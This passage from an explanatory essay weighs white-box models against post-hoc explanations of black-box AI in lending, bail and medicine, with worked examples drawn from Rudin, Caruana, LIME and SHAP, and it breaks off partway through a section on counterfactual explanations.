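# Explainable and black-box AI in high-stakes decisions: does being able to account for a decision reduce errors?

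## What black-box, white-box and accountable mean, and where errors come from

Courts, hospitals, lenders and welfare offices use AI systems to help decide who gets bail, treatment, credit or benefits. Most of these systems are statistical models that take facts about a person and return a score or a recommendation. People can follow how some models get from the facts to the score, but other models are opaque even to the engineers who built them. Researchers in explainable AI try to make those models understandable. Many people hope that understanding them will reduce wrong decisions. Whether it does depends on who understands what, and on where in the process the mistake occurs.

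*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning, which builds models from past data, developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative could be too many. No judge, doctor or lender avoids every error, with or without a model, so the useful comparison is between error rates.

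### One refusal, two models

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of $10,000. The bank uses a scorecard with four lines: two points for each missed payment in the past year, one point if debts exceed 40% of income, one point for less than a year in the current job, and one point off for an account older than five years. The bank refuses anyone with four or more points. She has two missed payments on file, modest debts, eight months in her job and a seven-year-old account. That makes four points, so the bank turns her down. She can check the sum herself and see that if one of those missed payments is a clerical mistake, her true score is two and she should get the loan.

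The scorecard is a white-box model, meaning it is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Many researchers call such models "inherently interpretable". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, declines to give one definition for every field, because what a person can follow varies with the subject. For data in a table, she suggests that a small number of factors is a good sign that a person can follow the model, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

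Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a model that runs two hundred items from her file through several hundred decision trees (branching chains of yes/no questions) and adds up the results. The model puts her chance of default at 31%, above the bank's limit of 25%, so the bank refuses her again. This is a black-box model because people cannot follow its path from input to output. Researchers disagree about whether the switch gives the bank any more accuracy.

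A model can be a black box because it is too complex to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested again. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the owner published it. Whether a model is a black box therefore depends partly on who is looking at it. If the bank keeps its four-line scorecard confidential, the scorecard is white-box for the bank's analysts but black-box for the woman the bank turned down.

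A bank with a black-box model can still send a loan applicant what looks like a reason for its decision. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output, produced by a separate method after the model has been built. One common type, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed to the output. For example, it might show that missed payments raised the applicant's estimated risk by nine percentage points and that her short time in the job raised it by four. Another type names a small change that would have reversed the result. Rudin's example is an applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Because a separate method produces the explanation, it may not match what happened inside the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed.

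### Transparency is not accountability

Transparency means giving people outside a system information about it, such as its code, data, rules and past results. The bank could be completely transparent and publish every one of its decision trees, but its model would still be a black box because nobody could follow it. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency, argues against assuming that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it.

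Access to published code may not be enough to check whether a particular output was right. A London School of Economics (LSE) blog post gives the example of a computerised lottery. An expert can read the code and confirm that it is written to draw a winner at random. But the randomness comes from passing conditions, such as the time of day or network traffic, that no later reviewer can recreate, so nobody can confirm that the right person won.

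Accountability is a relation between people. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes an actor who must explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case, the actor is the bank and the forum might be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He also says that transparency is not enough for accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum.

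Errors can go unnoticed for years even in code that anyone can read. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security hole that entered the OpenSSL code in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers depended on that code and thousands of skilled programmers worked with it, but nobody found the hole until 2014.

None of these properties guarantees the others. The bank can publish its white-box scorecard and ignore every complaint, which makes it transparent but not accountable. It can send out feature attributions while keeping the model secret and answering to no one. It can also use a black box and still be accountable, if an ombudsman can demand a justification for each refusal and order the bank to pay for poor ones. The justification then has to come from the bank's staff, because the actor in Bovens's definition is a person or an organisation,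 which can have a duty to explain and be penalised for a bad explanation, and a model can't.

### Five places where a decision goes wrong

An explanation that would reveal one kind of mistake often won't reveal another, so it helps to follow the loan from start to finish.

Errors can begin with the choice of goal, before anyone applies. A developer has to turn "lend to people who will repay" into a quantity that software can predict, such as a missed payment within two years. Under that goal, a borrower who pays three weeks late and then clears the whole debt counts as a failure. COMPAS similarly estimates the chance of an arrest, which is not the same as the chance of a crime. Explaining one applicant's score will not reveal this problem, because the explanation covers how the system made its prediction, not whether it predicts the right thing. To find the problem, the developer and an auditor,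 who examines the system from outside, need a justification of the goal itself.

Errors can also come from the data. If one of the woman's missed payments belongs to somebody with the same name, the model can work as designed and still return the wrong score. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one mistake; if the mistakes are independent of one another, the figure is about 73%. The affected person is often the only one who knows the true value, so an explanation is most useful when it reaches her. But it has to show what the bank entered, such as "two missed payments, in March and June" rather than just "payment history", so that she can check it.

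A model's prediction may still be wrong even with a sensible goal and clean data. Some errors are irreducible because two people with identical files can behave differently. Others occur when the model has learned the wrong thing. Rudin describes a neural network for reading x-rays that was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the equipment used, not the patient's condition. She argues that a white-box model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem. Developers and auditors are better placed to use such evidence because they see thousands of cases, while a doctor who sees one x-ray at a time is less likely to notice the pattern.

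Errors can also arise when a person uses the prediction. A loan officer who follows the model's recommendation when it is wrong shows overreliance, and one who rejects it when it is right shows underreliance. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. People can also misunderstand what a score covers. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A list of what the model leaves out might help the decision-maker more than an explanation of what it includes.

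Finally, a mistake may go uncorrected. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. It requires a reason specific enough to dispute and a body with the power to change the outcome. Rudin notes that without it, a prisoner can serve years too long because of one wrong entry in a complicated score, while the company that sells the score is unaffected. The affected person uses an explanation to build her case, and the court or ombudsman uses it to judge that case.

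### The arithmetic of advice

The person's use of the prediction is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider yes/no decisions in which a person receives an AI recommendation and then decides. The final decision is correct if the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. Turning that around gives the error rate:

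error = (1 − a) × w + a × (1 − r)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, w is how often the person follows the AI when it is wrong, and r is how often the person follows it when it is right. The first term is the rate of errors from overreliance, and the second is the rate of errors from underreliance.

If an AI reviews a thousand loan applications and is right 80% of the time, 800 of its recommendations are right and 200 are wrong.

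| | r | w | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 120 | 80 | 20% |
| Explanation that makes the AI more persuasive | 0.95 | 0.80 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad | 0.95 | 0.40 | 80 | 40 | 12% |

With the persuasive explanation, the officers accept forty more good recommendations and forty more bad ones. They follow the AI more often and may well feel better informed, but the bank makes as many mistakes as before. With the discerning explanation, they follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, and errors fall by two fifths.

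An AI deciding alone would also be wrong 20% of the time, so the officers don't reduce the error rate in the first two rows. To beat an AI with 80% accuracy, a person has to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, because right ones are four times as common. At 95% accuracy, the person has to be more than nineteen times as likely. Human–AI synergy, where the two together do better than either alone, therefore gets harder to reach as the AI improves.

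People who cannot tell good advice from bad follow both at the same rate, and Schoeffer and colleagues show that such people cannot be expected to beat an AI that is better than chance. If they follow an AI with 70% accuracy 70% of the time, they will be right in 58% of cases. They can still become more accurate by following the AI more often. With the 80% AI from the table, raising both r and w from 0.70 to 0.90 cuts the error rate from 38% to 26% without making anyone better at spotting mistakes. A rise in accuracy after people see explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations helped them catch errors. Testing whether they did requires looking at r and w separately.

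Researchers often don't report both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. The measures also differ. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, counts overreliance only among cases where the person first disagreed with the AI and then switched to its wrong answer. An officer who would have made the same mistake unaided counts towards w in the formula but is excluded from that measure. There is a good argument for leaving such cases out, since agreeing with a machine is not the same as relying on it, but it means that published overreliance rates cannot always be used directly in the formula.

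The formula has limits. It assumes there are only two options, so overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer, but a doctor choosing among ten diagnoses can reject a wrong one and pick another wrong one. It gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a bad loan. It takes the goal as given, so it doesn't count a badly chosen goal as an error. It also leaves out corrections made after the decision. If the bank in the first row later reversed two in five of its mistakes, 12% of its decisions would remain wrong, as many as with the discerning explanation. Two in five is optimistic for a lender, since people who wrongly received a loan do not appeal.

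People who want fewer wrong decisions disagree about which of these errors to reduce, and how. Rudin would use white-box models for high-stakes decisions wherever they perform as well as black boxes. Defenders of post-hoc explanation would keep the black box for its predictions and explain each output to people well enough to expose mistakes. Others would test a system's results without requiring explanations, which is close to the error analysis that the Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* suggests for important decisions that rest on complex algorithms. Still others hold that people are owed reasons for decisions that change their lives, even if giving those reasons does not change the error rate.

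## The case for using only white-box models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can follow, rather than build a black box and add a post-hoc explanation. She claims that people find more mistakes in a model they can read, and that a readable model usually predicts about as well as a black box, at least on the tabular data that courts, banks and hospitals keep. If both claims hold, a bank or a court has little reason to accept a black box.

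### A model that is its own explanation

The bank can show a refused applicant the same four-line scorecard that produced the refusal, so the explanation can't differ from the calculation. Rudin argues that any post-hoc explanation the bank still needs alongside a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, the bank could use the explanation as its model instead.

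With a readable model, the decision-maker can also see what the model leaves out, which helps when they know something that isn't in the file. Suppose the loan officer learns that the applicant's eight months in her job followed ten years in a similar post at the same hospital. The scorecard added one point for the short time in the job. Without that point she has three and gets the loan, so the officer can see exactly how much difference the new fact makes. The black box put her risk at 31%, above the limit of 25%, and the officer can't tell how far the same fact should lower that figure. Judges who use COMPAS face this problem whenever they try to combine the score with the seriousness of the current crime.

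Rudin also objects that attaching an explanation to a black box gives the developer two models to debug. When a result looks strange, the developer has to work out whether the black box made a mistake or the explanation misdescribed what the black box did.

She accepts that white-box models take more work. Someone has to decide what counts as readable in a given field, prepare inputs that people can understand, and solve a harder mathematical problem. She thinks that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. She also thinks companies have a financial reason to avoid the work, since a firm that charges for each prediction can't charge much for a rule that fits on a card.

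Companies often defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published model. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward people for becoming better risks, so an applicant who games it ends up doing what the bank wants. This argument works for the scorecard's line on missed payments, but less well for the line on old accounts, because an applicant who keeps a dormant account open just to get the point hasn't become a safer borrower. Many other useful predictors are also correlated with repayment without causing it.

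Rudin offers governments two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate white-box model exists. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate white-box methods are on the same task. Under the weaker rule the bank could keep its several hundred decision trees, but it would have to publish how much accuracy it gained from them. She concedes that governments could apply the stricter rule too broadly and drive companies out of areas where machine learning would help.

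### The asthma rule

The best example of a readable model exposing a dangerous mistake comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from many institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

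Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers were also testing a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would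 have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned to treat asthma patients as low risks. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining the network without those patients, but they shelved it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked like low risks. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also got asthma wrong, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

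Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a more flexible kind of white-box model and one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. Their model, a generalised additive model, has a separate curve for each fact. To score a patient, the model adds up the values from each curve, along with a few adjustments for pairs of facts such as age and cancer, and converts the total into a probability. A patient whose total equals the baseline has a risk of about 10%. If one fact adds a point to that total, the risk rises to about 23%. A doctor can look at the curve for age or temperature and see how much any value adds to the total.

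The model again wrongly lowered the risk for patients with asthma, and the researchers could fix this by deleting or redrawing the asthma term. It also lowered the risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the researchers think the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about either condition. If they are right, correcting the network only for asthma and then using it would have left other patients in danger.

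Checking the network's accuracy on held-back patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care and a model that treats asthma as protective scores better on the test. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, makes this point and adds that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know what would happen without it, and relying on the same prediction could be deadly for the patient.

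Exposing the mistake took medical knowledge as well as a readable model. Anyone could read the asthma rule, but only someone who knew about asthma would object to it. Even the researchers had only a suspicion about chest pain and wanted further investigation. A false pattern that sounds plausible could pass the same inspection. The researchers also found the faults before a model reached patients, so the case doesn't show how many deaths were avoided.

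### Cleaning the data on New York's power grid

Rudin came to her position through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data were messy and included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. When her team ran different algorithms on the same version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%.

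The team made larger gains by reading the results. Because they could see why a model gave a prediction, they spotted problems in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data was generated. They then corrected the data and ran the models again. According to Rudin, the most accurate models at the end of this process were sparse, with few, meaningful inputs. She concludes that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out much of the value of a readable model, because in practice developers can keep improving the data.

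Suppose the bank's black box is right one percentage point more often than its scorecard, so it makes ten fewer mistakes in a thousand applications. If the scorecard lets an analyst notice that one branch has been recording missed payments twice, and this fault causes more than ten of those thousand decisions to be wrong, the scorecard makes fewer mistakes than the black box once the analyst has fixed it.

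But Rudin's account of the grid project doesn't include a comparison team that cleaned the same data with a black box and post-hoc explanations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on white-box models. Careful engineers with good diagnostic tools might have found some of the same faults. The project is better evidence that fixing data can matter more than choosing an algorithm.

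### Three rules against 130 inputs

The most extreme white-box model in this debate predicts whether someone leaving jail will be arrested again within two years. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built it with an algorithm called CORELS. Rudin is one of the co-authors. The whole model is:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
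2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the model predicts arrest and the remaining lines don't matter. If one of those offences belongs to somebody else, he has only one prior, none of the first three rules fits him, and the prediction changes to no arrest. The model would also predict no arrest if he were 24.

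His lawyer can work all of this out on paper, and she can also object to the rules themselves. The first rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. Being readable doesn't make the rule a good one, but people can at least argue about it.

No human expert wrote the list. CORELS searches for the list of rules that gives the lowest value of:

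share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error on past cases by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so the algorithm discards whole families of lists as soon as it can prove that none of them could beat the best list so far. By the end, it has proved that no other list of this type would score better on this formula. If a short model performs badly, the analyst can therefore attribute the failure to the limits on the model rather than to a poor search.

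COMPAS, the secret commercial score, uses more than 130 inputs by Rudin's count. Angelino and colleagues compared it with their three rules on records from Broward County, Florida. The two were about equally accurate and, according to Rudin, had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Replacing COMPAS with the rules would therefore leave a court with about as many wrong predictions as before. But the comparison makes the secrecy hard to defend, because the court gets no clear gain in accuracy from it.

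But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it is weak evidence that simple rules can match complicated machine-learning models. Angelino and colleagues address this by reporting that their rule lists also match random forests, which combine many decision trees. However, they warn against turning such lists into policy, because the rules predict arrests without identifying causes and don't account for the difference in harm between wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone.

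A short model also gives staff fewer chances to type something wrong. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with n entries has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of containing a mistake, which is about 73% for COMPAS and about 3% for a rule with three inputs.

These figures count forms that contain a mistake, but not every mistake changes the output. If a clerk records seven prior offences instead of six, the third rule still applies. An error is more likely to change the output of a short rule, because each input has more influence. But for errors to change the results of both systems equally often, an error in a COMPAS entry would have to be about 43 times less likely to matter, because there are about 43 times as many entries. That could be true if most of the 130 answers barely affect the score, but then it's hard to see why staff should collect them. Rudin assumed the 1% rate rather than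 measuring it, although she does report that typing errors have sometimes determined bail decisions. A defendant can also check three facts in a minute, while few would check all 130.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

Many researchers believe that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin traces some of this belief to a widely used graph from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The graph was not based on data, and its axes had no units. Rudin argues that models can be readable without losing accuracy, but she limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, which means tables whose columns, such as age or number of missed payments, make sense to a person.

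In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered a white-box model instead. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes the model. The data covered about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 facts about each applicant. The team sorted these facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. For each group the model adds up points and converts them into a probability of default. A second layer weights the ten probabilities and combines them into a final one. The team also constrained the model so that a longer credit history, for example, can never raise the estimated risk.

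To test the model, the team divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. On average, the two-layer model scored slightly higher than every other model. Its lead was statistically significant over some of the black boxes, including random forests and boosted trees, but not all. The small lead matters less than the fact that the model did no worse than the black boxes. Before training, the team had converted each fact into ranges, such as credit histories of under 48 months. This step improved every model they tried, including the black boxes, and afterward all the models performed about equally well. This fits Rudin's view that preparing the data matters more than the choice of algorithm.

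The result is limited because the team tested its own model on one dataset, in which an unusually large share of applicants, about half, fell seriously behind on payments. The black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and neural networks with up to eight layers. These were strong methods at the time, but a newer method might do better. Rudin's weaker proposal would be useful here, because lenders would have to repeat the comparison each time they adopted a newer method.

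Caruana and colleagues compared models' AUC on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | Type | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | White-box | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | White-box | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | Black-box | 0.846 | 0.767 |
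| Boosted trees | Black-box | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model performs about as well as the black boxes on both tasks. It is safer to call it level with the best black boxes than ahead of them, because the comparison includes no neural network, and the 1990s neural network beat logistic regression on the same pneumonia data by about 0.02, slightly more than the additive model did. Logistic regression, the simplest model in the table, does clearly worse than the others on readmission, so simplicity does seem to hurt performance on that task.

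The readmission model also stretches the meaning of "white-box", because it has more than 4,000 terms and no doctor will read them all. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing, for each patient, the terms that raise the risk most. One patient's list begins with 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year. Such a list resembles a feature attribution, but it shows the numbers the model actually added up. Still, someone who reads six terms out of 4,000 can easily miss another misleading rule like the one about asthma. Some of the best evidence that white-box models match black boxes therefore comes from models that people can follow one case at a time but would struggle to inspect as a whole.

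Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, who had no white-box method of their own to promote, tested both of Rudin's claims in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They used two public problems: finding Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in King County, Washington, to help tax assessors decide where to inspect. White-box and black-box models performed about the same on general measures of accuracy. The black boxes did better only on measures tied to the system's purpose, such as precision among the top 25% of cases.

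If a school can tutor 100 of its 400 students, it needs to know how many of the 100 students the model ranks as most at risk would otherwise fail. How well the model ranks the other 300 hardly matters. A white-box model can match a black box on overall accuracy and still place some of the wrong students in that top 100. Anyone who claims that a white-box model performs as well should show it on the measure that fits the decision.

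Bell and colleagues also tested how well people understood the models. Participants looked at a student or a house, predicted how the model would classify it, and named the feature that mattered most. The results for white-box and black-box models did not differ significantly. Despite detailed instructions, participants who saw a decision tree often named the feature at the top of the diagram even when another one mattered more. The study is evidence against assuming that a loan officer or a teacher will understand a model because its designer calls it interpretable. It doesn't refute Rudin's point about debugging, because the participants weren't asked to find a fault like the asthma rule and didn't have weeks to study the model, as a developer might.

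A more recent study, Zhang's *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), found that requiring a readable policy reduced profit, though in a low-stakes setting. It used an experiment in which a retailer had posted a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers. The task was to choose who should get a coupon to maximise profit. Zhang required the white-box policy to fit into one sentence that a shop assistant could say aloud. The best policy with three clauses was, roughly, to send the coupon to people who bought a lot at Christmas over the past two years but did not spend heavily in spring, or who spent little during last year's holiday promotion.

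This policy earned $2.80 per customer on data that Zhang had set aside for testing. The best black box, a deep neural network, earned $3.03, but the difference of 23 cents, or 7.5%, was not statistically significant once the sentence had three clauses. Two other black-box methods did about as well as the same sentence, earning $2.78 and $2.70. Posting the coupon to everyone earned $2.42. Zhang thinks the sentence did well partly because customers responded to the coupon in similar ways, and expects black boxes to do better where people vary more or where there is more data.

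Zhang also tried training the black box first and then finding the sentence that best matched it. That sentence earned only $2.59, because it also copied the black box's mistakes. An organisation that wants a simple policy does better building one directly from the data, which supports Rudin's advice to start with a readable model.

### Many good models for the same data

Rudin has a theory about why readable models are so often about as accurate as black-box models. Because any dataset is finite, many different models will fit it about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models, so an analyst who looks hard enough should be able to find one that is both accurate and readable.

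The argument depends heavily on the word "probably", because a large collection of good models could consist entirely of complicated ones. Rudin suspects the theory is true but doesn't present it as a proof that a simple model always exists. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same table of data, as one would expect if the theory were true. The FICO results are an example. Where one algorithm clearly beats the rest, the theory gives much less reason to expect that a simple model will perform as well.

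An awkward consequence of the theory is that a person's outcome can also depend on which of several equally accurate models is used. Two models that are each right 80% of the time can disagree about as many as 40% of applicants, if they make their mistakes on different people. In Zhang's study, the three-clause sentence and the neural network each chose about 18% of customers, yet they disagreed about 24% of all customers. This hardly matters for a coupon, but a bank could refuse a woman a loan under one readable scorecard and accept her under another that is just as accurate. The bank's explanation would be faithful, and she could check every point, but it would not tell her why the bank chose that scorecard. Rudin regards the abundance of models as an advantage, since experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. The bank therefore has good reason to justify its choice of model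 as well as its use of the model in each case.

### Text and images

The case for white-box models is weakest when the data are free text or images. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have greatly improved computer vision, and she names image and speech recognition as fields where the choice of algorithm affects performance. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would not help a reader even if it predicted accurately.

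Rudin's answer is to build a readable last step into the network. She and her colleagues designed one that recognises birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of photographs from its training. It may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles one stored head and its throat resembles one stored throat. The network weights these similarities and adds them up to reach its answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. A person can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. But the network learned its own measure of similarity, and a person can't follow how it scored two throats as similar.

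To use text in a white-box model, developers usually turn it into columns of data first. The grid project did something like this with its trouble tickets, and the readmission model used summaries of doctors' notes. The method works when developers know in advance what to look for, but it loses whatever the columns leave out. None of the comparisons with COMPAS, on credit or in hospitals included a large language model that works from whole documents, so their finding of equal accuracy can't be extended to that kind of task.

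A hospital could feed a neural network's x-ray findings into an additive model, but the network would still be a black box. The pneumonia data recorded chest x-ray findings, such as a collapsed lung, as yes-or-no entries. A doctor can question a radiologist who supplies those entries and follow the rest of the calculation. If a network supplies them, the additive model still shows exactly how much the collapsed lung added to the patient's risk, but nobody can follow how the network found it. A network that relied on the word "portable" instead of the patient's lungs could pass on a false finding, and the additive model would count it as if it were true.

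## The case for explaining black boxes, and whether the explanations are true

If no readable model can find a collapsed lung as reliably as a neural network, a hospital that insists on readable models will miss more collapsed lungs. Defenders of post-hoc explanation would keep the network and use a separate method to find out what it relied on, so that developers, doctors and auditors can look for its mistakes. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them.

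### What a readable model can cost

The argument sometimes applies to tabular data too. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained several models on about 26,000 past loans and tested them on another 6,517. Logistic regression, the white-box model, made 1,043 mistakes, missing 473 of the 1,422 defaults and wrongly flagging 570 people who repaid. A random forest, which is a black box, made 414 mistakes, missing 370 defaults and wrongly flagging 44 people.

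Logistic regression is one of the less accurate white-box models, and an additive model like the one in the pneumonia study might close much of the gap. If the bank tries such a model and a gap remains, the white-box model is the better choice only if people who can read it catch enough mistakes to make up the difference.

Defenders also value explanation methods that work on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a bank using such a method could replace its model with a better one, or compare two candidates, without changing how it explains them. They also warn that tests on held-back data can overstate a model's accuracy. In one dataset they mention, patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the outcome in both the training and test data. A model that used the ID number would pass the test and fail on new patients. An explanation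 that listed "patient ID" as the main reason would reveal the problem.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, explains one output by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near that case. For the refused loan applicant, whose risk the black box put at 31%, it would work roughly like this:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of her file, each with a random selection of facts removed or replaced.
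2. Run every copy through the black box and record the risk it returns.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like her real file.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few facts that comes as close as possible to the recorded risks.
5. Report the weights in that sum as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the black box's output for an altered copy z, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. For text, LIME removes words. For images, it greys out patches.

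The choice of what to remove limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The colour covers the whole image, so no combination of patches can explain the label. A weighted sum will also fit badly if the black box's output varies sharply even among files very similar to the applicant's. LIME can measure how badly the sum fits, and the bank could report that figure with the explanation.

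### SHAP: sharing out the credit

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the black box's average predicted risk across all applicants is 12%. SHAP starts from that figure and adds the facts in the woman's file one at a time, crediting each fact with the change it makes. After the last fact is added, the predicted risk is 31%, so the credits add up to 19 percentage points.

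The order in which facts are added matters, because a short time in the job may raise the risk more once the missed payments have been added. SHAP therefore averages each fact's credit over every possible order. With two hundred facts there are far too many orders to try, so the software usually estimates the average.

With only two inputs, A and B, anyone can do the sum. A's share is

φ(A) = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

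where v is the model's output with only those facts present. The first half is the difference A makes when it comes first, and the second half is the difference it makes when it comes after B.

Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three conditions for this kind of attribution. The inputs' shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get no share, and an input's share must never fall when the model changes to depend on it more. These are sensible conditions for dividing credit, but they don't guarantee that the attributions will help someone find an error.

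### Two rules with the same attribution

Suppose one bank refuses applicants who have both a missed payment and less than a year in their job, and a second bank refuses applicants who have either one. Both banks refuse an applicant with a missed payment and a new job. To explain the refusals, both compare her with someone who has neither.

| Facts that are true | Refuse if both | Refuse if either |
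|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

At the first bank, A makes no difference when it comes first and a difference of 1 when it comes after B, so its share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. At the second bank, A makes a difference of 1 when it comes first and none when it comes after B, so its share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. B's share is also 0.5 at both banks. Both banks can therefore tell her that half the refusal is due to the missed payment and half to the new job.

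Now suppose the missed payment on her record was someone else's. Correcting the record would get her the loan at the first bank but not at the second. The attribution doesn't tell her which bank she is dealing with, and she needs to know that before she spends a month disputing the entry. Both banks calculated the attribution correctly, but it measures the fact's share of the decision, not what would happen without that fact.

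The shares also depend on whom the banks compare her with. If they instead use a population in which half of people have a missed payment and half, independently, have a new job, each input gets 0.375 at the first bank and 0.125 at the second. The explanations now differ, but they could mislead her more. Subtracting the missed payment's share leaves a score of 0.625 at the first bank and 0.875 at the second, while the true scores after the correction would be 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want researchers to report them with the result.

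### Counterfactual explanations and saliency maps

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. To make one, the bank first decides which facts may change and how to compare the size of different changes. Software then searches for the smallest change that makes the model accept the applicant. These explanations show a difference between the two banks that the 0.5 attributions hid. At the first bank, the explanation could be "no missed payment". At the second, no single change is enough, so the explanation has to name both facts.

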